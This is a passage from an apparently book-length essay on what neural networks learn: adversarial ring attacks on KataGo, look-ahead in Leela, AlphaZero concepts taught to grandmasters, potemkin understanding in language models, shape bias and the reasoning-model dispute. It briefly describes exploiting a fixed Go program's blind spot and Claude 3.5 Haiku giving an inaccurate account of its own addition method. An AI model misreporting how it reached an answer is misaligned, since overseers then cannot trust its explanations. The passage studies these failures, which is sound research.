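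Shin's match suggests that KataGo is still stronger than the best human in ordinary play, since he needed a head start even when it had little time to search. Pelrine's games show how badly it can play when an opponent chooses the positions. A program that lost every game with a large ring would always lose to an opponent who could create one every time, but if rings occurred by chance in only one game in a thousand, the weakness would hardly affect its rating.

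Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, prefers "typically superhuman". Tseng and colleagues propose a separate worst-case standard, human robustness, under which a program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would not make. None of the three defended programs met it.

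One could object that this standard is unfair to machines, because Wang and colleagues could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter questioned whether someone who found a chess champion's weaknesses by querying a simulation of him millions of times would really be the one beating him. Human champions may well have undiscovered weaknesses also. But although finding KataGo's weakness took a great deal of computing, even an amateur who has studied the games can use it. A human champion who lost a ring this way would probably watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

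## What chess networks compute and what people can learn from them

KataGo relies on search to look ahead, but a network might also learn to work out future moves within a single forward pass. Such a network would contain more than simple heuristics about the current board. Researchers have looked for this ability in chess networks. They have also used chess to test whether people can learn what a network has learned, since the best chess programs are stronger than any human player.

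### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, as KataGo does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. A similar Leela network without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best players.

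The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The logit of a move depends only on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move by working out what follows, its activations at h4 should affect the choice, even though the knight never goes there.

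They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they searched for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that stopped Leela from choosing the winning move but hardly affected a much weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, patching had the largest effect at the changed square in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers.

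The same pattern appeared across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Patching the changed square or the first move's landing square also had a large effect, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

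One of the network's 360 attention heads, L12H12, often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight for this link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The link mattered less in most puzzles, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

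Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would stand there. In 60 per cent of the puzzles in this test, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes what a rook on h4 would attack before any rook is there.

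Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations and the first move's landing square. Using activations from after layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

### How the choice of puzzles limits the claim

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 (2.5 per cent). They discarded a puzzle if the weaker network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10 per cent, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50 per cent. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. The remaining puzzles are therefore positions where simple heuristics tend to fail and Leela succeeds.

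The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a piece the player has deliberately given up. The effects were generally weaker in puzzles without such a capture. The experiments therefore show that the network represents future moves and depends on them in some positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

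The findings could still fit the heuristic view if the network has learned many tactical patterns. If a knight sacrifice on one square often precedes a rook checkmate on another, recognising the pattern could activate both squares without step-by-step calculation. The heads for particular pieces make a pure lookup less likely, because the network seems to use them to compute the consequences of the third move. But those heads could be simple rules, and planning made up of such rules is consistent with the heuristic view. The findings do contradict the narrower claim that a network judges a move only by what is on the board now.

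### How far ahead the network looks

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could also predict the seventh move, with low accuracy but better than a probe on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

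The effects depended strongly on the type of position. The fifth move mattered most when the opponent captured the player's piece on both the second and fourth moves, and hardly at all when the player's fifth move was a capture on the square where the opponent had just moved. The attention head L12H12 responded to the same pattern of captures whether it came early or late in the sequence. This suggests a mechanism that is more general than a memorised list of tactics but works only for certain kinds of sequence. The head also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate.

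Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. One would expect this if the network compares both lines, but Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

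### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network can also compute the right move and then output another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of each Leela layer directly to the output step to see which move the network would make if it stopped there. In one puzzle, early layers favoured capturing pieces, layer 9 favoured giving check, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

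In many other puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Look-ahead seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles too. Probes could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent in the solved puzzles, and cutting the link in L12H12 again had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

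The discarded moves were mostly checks and captures, often sacrifices, and the network replaced them with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused this. They calculated a direction in the activations that changed how much the opponent's threats influenced the network, and used it to reduce that influence in layer 13. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

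That figure probably overstates how many solutions the preference had blocked. Puzzles are designed to contain a winning blow, so pushing the network towards attack will tend to help even when it hasn't already found the answer. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. Across that set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

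The last layer also helps in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. The preference for safety therefore seems to be a useful heuristic, and the forgotten puzzles are among its exceptions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the right move. Training would have pushed the network towards the solutions if such positions had come up, but they most likely never did.

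### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero

The second claim, that a network's knowledge is beyond people, seems most plausible for a program that has never seen a human game. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its network. They wrote programs to measure more than a hundred concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops, and added others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, such as how safe the king is and how freely the pieces can move.

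For each concept, linear probes were trained on positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in the network's training. The probes could predict many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. They did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so training the network must have made the information easier to extract. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of the network's million training steps and then rose quickly.

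The researchers also fitted a simple model to the network's estimate of who would win, using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. During training, the values it gave the pieces approached those beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Mobility and king safety became important later than the number of pieces. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, saw a similar order when he compared games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version at training step 16,000 misjudged the value of pieces, and the main difference between the versions at steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

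These results show that AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge, but they leave much of the network unexplained. Probes cannot show that the network uses a concept. Their accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the 20 layers, so the later layers must do something else, and McGrath and colleagues could not interpret most of the patterns they found there. Probes also became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's measure of threats as AlphaZero grew stronger.

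### Extracting concepts nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find new knowledge in those later layers and teach it to people. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points higher than the other, chose different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something the program learned late in training.

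For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the activations that separates the two:

v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in a rejected line), at every step

Suppose a layer has three neurons. At the first step, their activations are 5, 2 and 4 in the preferred line and 1, 2 and 6 in the rejected one. At the second step, they are 4, 3 and 7 in the preferred line and 2, 5 and 5 in the rejected one. Only the first neuron is higher in the preferred line both times, so v = (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition. The method also minimizes the sum of the absolute values in v, so that v involves few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation also needs something like a minimum gap. For some concepts, the inequality is reversed,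 because the preferred line avoids something rather than causing it.

Each direction is a candidate concept, and other positions that satisfy its conditions are examples of it. Schut and colleagues then tested whether each candidate could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the example positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. It learned the concept faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

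To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the main directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty test is indirect because it compares how one network responds to two sets of games. Grandmasters may know an idea that rarely comes up in their games or that AlphaZero's network represents differently. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, and may be new in where AlphaZero applies it.

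### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), identifies them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the individual scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set.

In the first phase, the players tried to solve about four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

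| Player | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though player 4 solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 that looks too small. If eight gains and two losses add up to 11 puzzles across 13 concepts, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven that the published figure implies.

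The paper describes no control group. The puzzles in the third phase may have been easier by chance, since a random split of so few puzzles can be uneven. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may have learned to expect complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level are less prone to this. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have helped to test both possibilities, and the researchers did make this comparison for the AI student.

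Matching AlphaZero's moves is also not quite the same as playing well. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies in a well-known opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply that many experts consider equally good. Search may correct some of these differences between training runs, but not all differences between AlphaZero's aims and a human player's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero chose a move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also drew and would have given the opponent chances to go wrong.

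In other cases, the scores may understate what the players learned. Schut and colleagues observed that players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

### The network's concept or the player's own?

The players received example puzzles without definitions of the concepts or labels showing which concept each puzzle illustrated. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero's line moved it to g5 first, provoking a black pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance would weaken the cover of Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king.

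The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe it as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. But they admit it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common.

Many rules could fit so few examples. A player who had learned to provoke a weakness before attacking, or to distrust the most natural move, might find some of AlphaZero's moves in the new puzzles. The network's own version is a direction among 16,384 neurons in one of the layers studied, which nobody could memorise. The AI student also improved on random positions after training on one concept, which suggests that the examples taught something broader.

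One of the failures shows that the same move can come from different ideas. In a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before any teaching. The player understood the general plan but had missed a queen move that was part of AlphaZero's version, saying "it didn't occur to me". In a later puzzle for the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it.

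In a stricter test, the players would write down the rule they had learned, then choose moves in positions where that rule and the network's direction favour different ones. They could also solve puzzles for concepts they had not studied. If their scores rose just as much on those, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

The study is modest evidence that the best players can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, at least well enough to find more of its moves. It cannot show how much they can learn, because the researchers selected concepts for teachability, and more than half of the players' answers still differed from AlphaZero's after the lesson. A rule that players devise themselves may be as useful for finding good moves as the network's own, but it is less useful for predicting where the network will go wrong, because two rules that agree on the examples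 can fail in different positions.

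## How learned knowledge differs from human understanding

A grandmaster's score on AlphaZero's puzzles does not show which idea led to the right moves, and a network's correct predictions similarly do not show whether it understands what it predicts. "Understanding" covers several abilities. People who have one usually have the others, so one good exam result is a reasonable sign of the rest, but networks often have only some of them.

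### Four tests of understanding

People generally expect someone who understands a principle to apply it to unfamiliar cases, know where it fails, answer what-if questions and explain it. The philosopher Beisbart describes a similar list by Alison Hills in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025). In her account, someone who understands why something happened can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and infer the result from the cause and the cause from the result. They can also make both inferences in slightly different cases.

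Knowing where a principle fails is an ability that matters a great deal for heuristics, though Hills's list has no separate entry for it. A doctor who knows that a rule of thumb fails in pregnancy can still use it safely for other patients.

The models in earlier sections pass some of these tests and fail others. The 15 puzzle network solved almost every random board but failed with high confidence on a board that was already solved. The readable pneumonia model explained every prediction but was wrong about what would happen to asthma patients without intensive care. Claude 3.5 Haiku added correctly but described a method it had not used.

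The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals, which cannot explain themselves either. A cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because it had been reacting to small movements that questioners made without noticing. Asking more questions in the usual way would not have revealed this, because the horse would have kept answering correctly.

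### Concepts that models define but misapply

School exams can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a few questions are enough to expose it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that these exams are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

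"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of texts that people will label entirely correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it labels every text in the keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f* on other texts. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

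Suppose people interpreted "haiku" in only two ways, the correct one and one with eight syllables in the middle line. A single correct haiku would then be a keystone, an example that is enough to test whether a person understands the term, because anyone with the wrong interpretation would reject it. A model that accepted any poem with three short lines would also pass this test without having learned to count syllables.

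The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to decide whether given examples were genuine, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. These are the shares of wrong answers:

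| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The paper doubles its classification error rates, so 1 corresponds to guessing. Its headline rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got 27.5 per cent of the answers wrong.

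The models clearly could define many concepts that they did not apply reliably. It is less clear that people would do better, because no human group took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, such as GPT-4o explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme and then writing lines that don't rhyme. But students also memorise definitions they cannot use, so defining a concept may be poor evidence of understanding in people too. Some of the other questions leave room for disagreement, such as those on psychological concepts, where models judged posts from an internet forum and experts' opinions served as the right answers.

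To answer the objection about definitions, the researchers also required a model to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. This only modestly improved its chances of answering all ten further questions correctly. That standard is demanding, however. If answers are independent, a model that is right 72.5 per cent of the time would get all ten right in only 4 per cent of attempts, and a person who is right 95 per cent of the time would do so in 60 per cent.

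In another test, a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then had to classify the text as one or the other in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 per cent for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so its errors seem to have had some other cause.

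Another procedure needs no human graders. After a model answers an exam question correctly, it writes five related questions, gives each a correct answer and a slightly incorrect one, and then grades its own answers. In 31 per cent of cases, the grade differed from the expected one. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected this answer when grading it.

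The researchers call the result a lower bound because each mismatch must come from a bad answer or a bad grade, and some errors go unnoticed when both are bad. But it is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every slip counts as a misunderstanding, because the total also includes cases where a model was supposed to write a slightly wrong answer and accidentally wrote a right one.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But a correct definition is still weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person, because definitions and examples appear in different kinds of text, and nothing in training requires a network to use the same internal rule for both.

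### Recognising objects by their shape

People can usually name an animal from its silhouette. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested whether the image network VGG-19 could do something similar. The researchers filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object. VGG-19 ranked the shape's correct label first for only five of them, and on average ranked it 209th among its possible answers. The network relied on shape more for manufactured objects than for animals.

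Another of their experiments suggested that networks used short stretches of the outline. When the researchers rearranged outlines to keep the local edges but not the overall shape, human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed only the local edges, people had no difficulty but the networks failed.

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes similar work by Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues, whose images included a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. People almost always labeled it "cat", while four networks tended to label it "elephant". Neither answer is strictly wrong, so the experiment measures a preference. A plain black silhouette tests ability better because it has a right answer.

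In a study published in *iScience* on 17 September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested how well people and neural networks recognise objects in altered pictures. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and tested more than 200 networks of many designs. Some images were plain silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its outline. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object, and none matched the human pattern of results across all conditions.

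The reason is probably similar to what happened with the bird photographs. Cats in ordinary photographs have fur, and a network can recognise fur from almost any patch of the animal, so texture is easy to extract and predicts the label well. Training photographs hardly ever contain silhouettes, which have no visible fur.

Voss (2026) goes further in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, concluding that the gap is structural and that more data or larger networks will not close it. Comparing 200 trained networks cannot establish this, because they may share training methods as well as design features. There is also evidence that training matters. *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (2025) describes networks trained on large letters made of smaller parts, with either the arrangement of the parts or the parts themselves as the cue. The networks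 that learned the arrangement coped better with rotation, changes of size and unfamiliar parts. When both cues were available, the networks relied mainly on the arrangement.

Vision networks also differ in how well they recognize objects by their overall shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested them on pairs of images in which the same pieces were arranged to show two different objects. A network that relies only on the pieces cannot classify both images correctly. Some networks did much better than others, and vision transformers trained without labels, such as DINOv2, were among the strongest.

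An object's outline is only part of its shape, which people also judge from shading and inner edges. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) included these other cues by replacing the textures of objects in 120,000 images taken from many viewpoints. People again gave shape more weight than networks did. The difference therefore seems general, though its size depends on the network, and training could probably reduce it.

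### The dispute over reasoning models

In 2025, a team at Apple applied a harder version of the first test to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* used puzzles that become longer while their rules stay the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has

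moves = 2ⁿ − 1

so five discs need 31 moves and ten discs need 1,023. Someone who understands the method can in principle use it for any number of discs.

The Apple team compared reasoning models, including a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that answered directly. On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length both kinds of model failed completely. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls this a prominent and credible critique of the idea that the models' chains of thought amount to reasoning.

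Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised three objections to the design. First, the models had to write out every move, and long solutions would exceed their output limits. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. Third, models that failed to list the moves for 15 discs could write a short program to generate them.

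These objections explain some of the failures. At about ten tokens per move, 15 discs would need more than 300,000 tokens, several times the limit of 64,000. Ten discs would need only about 10,000, so the limit does not explain why models failed there. The impossible river puzzles were a mistake, but Claude also failed on a version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 trips. The program shows that a model can state the method, though the model could have recalled it from one of many textbooks.

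A collapse in accuracy also may not show a lack of understanding, because occasional mistakes add up over many moves. A model that knows the method and makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would solve the puzzle with seven discs in 88 per cent of attempts, ten discs in 36 per cent and 12 discs in less than 2 per cent. A person working without a chance to correct mistakes would show a similar decline. This does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder, or why they made early mistakes in the river puzzle, which needs few moves. Those findings fit better with a method that works mainly on familiar puzzles.

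Any account of reasoning models also has to explain their success in mathematics. Soon after the Apple paper appeared, such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems each year. In May 2026, Quanta Magazine reports, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. The model could not have memorised a solution, because nobody had one, and every step of its proof had to be correct. It is therefore hard to maintain that these models can only repeat familiar patterns of reasoning, unless "pattern" covers pieces so small that combining them produces new mathematics.

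The two kinds of result are compatible because the tasks test different abilities. A long Tower of Hanoi solution requires a thousand nearly identical steps without an error. To find a proof, the model needs a useful idea, but it can try several approaches and abandon the bad ones. Heuristics are well suited to choosing which approach to try, as in a Go program's search. A model could therefore be excellent at research problems and still fail at long, repetitive procedures, though people expect roughly the opposite from a machine.

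A reader or a proof-checking program can determine from the text of a proof whether the written reasons support the conclusion. That check doesn't establish whether the text describes how the model found the proof, and the addition study showed that these two questions can have different answers. A model that wrote a valid proof has explained why the theorem is true, even if the proof doesn't describe the computation that produced it.

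### Structure at a coarser level

Some of the dispute is about the level at which to describe a network. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), the Yale linguist Tom McCoy compares language models to a pointillist painting, which is a collection of dots up close but shows a pattern from further away. Similarly, McCoy argues, a model can learn symbolic structure even though it learned from statistics over vast amounts of text. Symbolic structure means rules that apply to anything of the right kind, such as "swap the first two items", whatever the items are.

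The small network that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113 learned to do so when gradient descent adjusted its weights to fit examples. No single weight stands for addition, yet "it adds the two numbers" accurately describes the whole network, and we can use that description to predict its output for pairs it has never seen. If "merely statistical" means that no such description can apply, then this network is not merely statistical.

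Experiments are needed to determine whether a coarse description applies to a particular network. For example, "it solves the 15 puzzle" does not fully describe Bhatia's network, which fails on easy boards. A good coarse description should hold for unusual inputs, and changing the part of the network that supposedly represents a symbol should change the output accordingly.

McCoy's earlier work shows how such a description can be only partly right. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), he and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher in which every letter is shifted by the same number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the decoded sentence was likely English and only 13 per cent of the time when it was unlikely. A purely symbolic procedure would have done equally well on both, because the rule does not depend on what the message means. GPT-4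 is now an old model, but the test remains useful because it can show whether the statistics of text still affect a model's answers when the rule alone should decide them.

### What people know but cannot explain

People seem to know how to do many things without being able to explain their method. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a face among thousands of others, which most people can do without being able to say how. Riding a bicycle and judging whether a sentence sounds right are similar. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games may also have learned more than they could put into words.

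People also give wrong explanations of their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often construct such explanations from common beliefs about why someone would make a choice. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers.

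Much human judgement relies on heuristics too. In the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the letter K is more common at the beginning of English words or in third position. Most chose the beginning, because words that start with K come to mind more easily, but K is more common in third position. Tversky and Kahneman called this reliance on ease of recall the availability heuristic. Research on shortcuts in neural networks uses "heuristic" in a related sense.

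Heuristics can also be an advantage. Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and chose the city they recognised. The Americans knew both names, so they could not use this rule.

People use hidden heuristics as well as understanding, so heuristics alone do not distinguish networks from people. One difference is that people's heuristics are easier for other people to anticipate. Teachers know the common mistakes in long division, and chess coaches know what beginners overlook, but nobody has a comparable sense, from long experience, of where a network will fail. Networks are easier to examine directly, however, because researchers can record every activation, change any of them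 and run the same input again, which they cannot do with a brain.

### Confirmation bias and rare examples

People also neglect exceptions, but differently from networks. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tested sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so these sets fitted it too. Testing a set such as 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Only 6 of the 29 participants named the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

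This is one part of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. It isn't always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases where a rule should hold is often the quickest way to find an error in it, especially if the rule covers few cases.

The other part is how people weigh evidence they already have. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Each group found the study that agreed with its own view more convincing.

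In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, a network does not choose its examples and cannot dismiss an inconvenient one as unreliable. As in the one-weight bird model, an example that contradicts a confident prediction changes the weights more than one that agrees with it. Ordinary examples outweigh exceptions only when there are enough of them. By contrast, a person with confirmation bias may give a contrary case less weight the more firmly they hold the belief.

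So the remedies differ. More contrary evidence may not persuade a person who discounts it, and in the death penalty study, many participants became more convinced of their original view after reading the mixed evidence. Showing a network the exceptions more often can be enough to correct it, as it largely was with the bird photographs.

The contrast is weaker for networks that produce their own training data. KataGo trains on games against itself, in which neither side is likely to attack a ring. This has much the same effect as testing only sets such as 8, 10, 12, but the cause is different, because training gives full weight to a lost ring whenever one occurs.

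### Learning about the world from an opaque network

People might understand the world better by using a network even if the network itself understands nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether the network's opacity prevents this. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". In her view, the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

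One of Sullivan's examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a growth's appearance is related to whether it is malignant, so the network can add to their understanding even though they cannot follow its computation. She contrasts it with a network that predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers interpreted the result as evidence for a biological theory, but there was little independent evidence linking facial features to that theory, and making the network transparent would not have solved this problem.

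The pneumonia model supports Sullivan's position. Its asthma rule was already easy to read, and more transparency would not have supplied the missing evidence about how recorded deaths related to the danger of the illness.

The coloured patches in the skin photographs are harder for Sullivan's account to handle. Medical knowledge linked the appearance of growths to cancer, but Nauta and colleagues' network based many of its answers on the patches instead. Evidence about skin cancer can't explain those answers. Sullivan does accept that people need some general knowledge of how a model works, such as which features it responds to. The patch case suggests that this knowledge can be hard to get, because researchers had to make new images to find out what the network was using.

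Beisbart asks a narrower question. Suppose scientists train a network, know how to run it and get an accurate prediction, but know little about what happens inside. Do they now understand why the predicted event occurred? He draws five conditions from existing theories of understanding:

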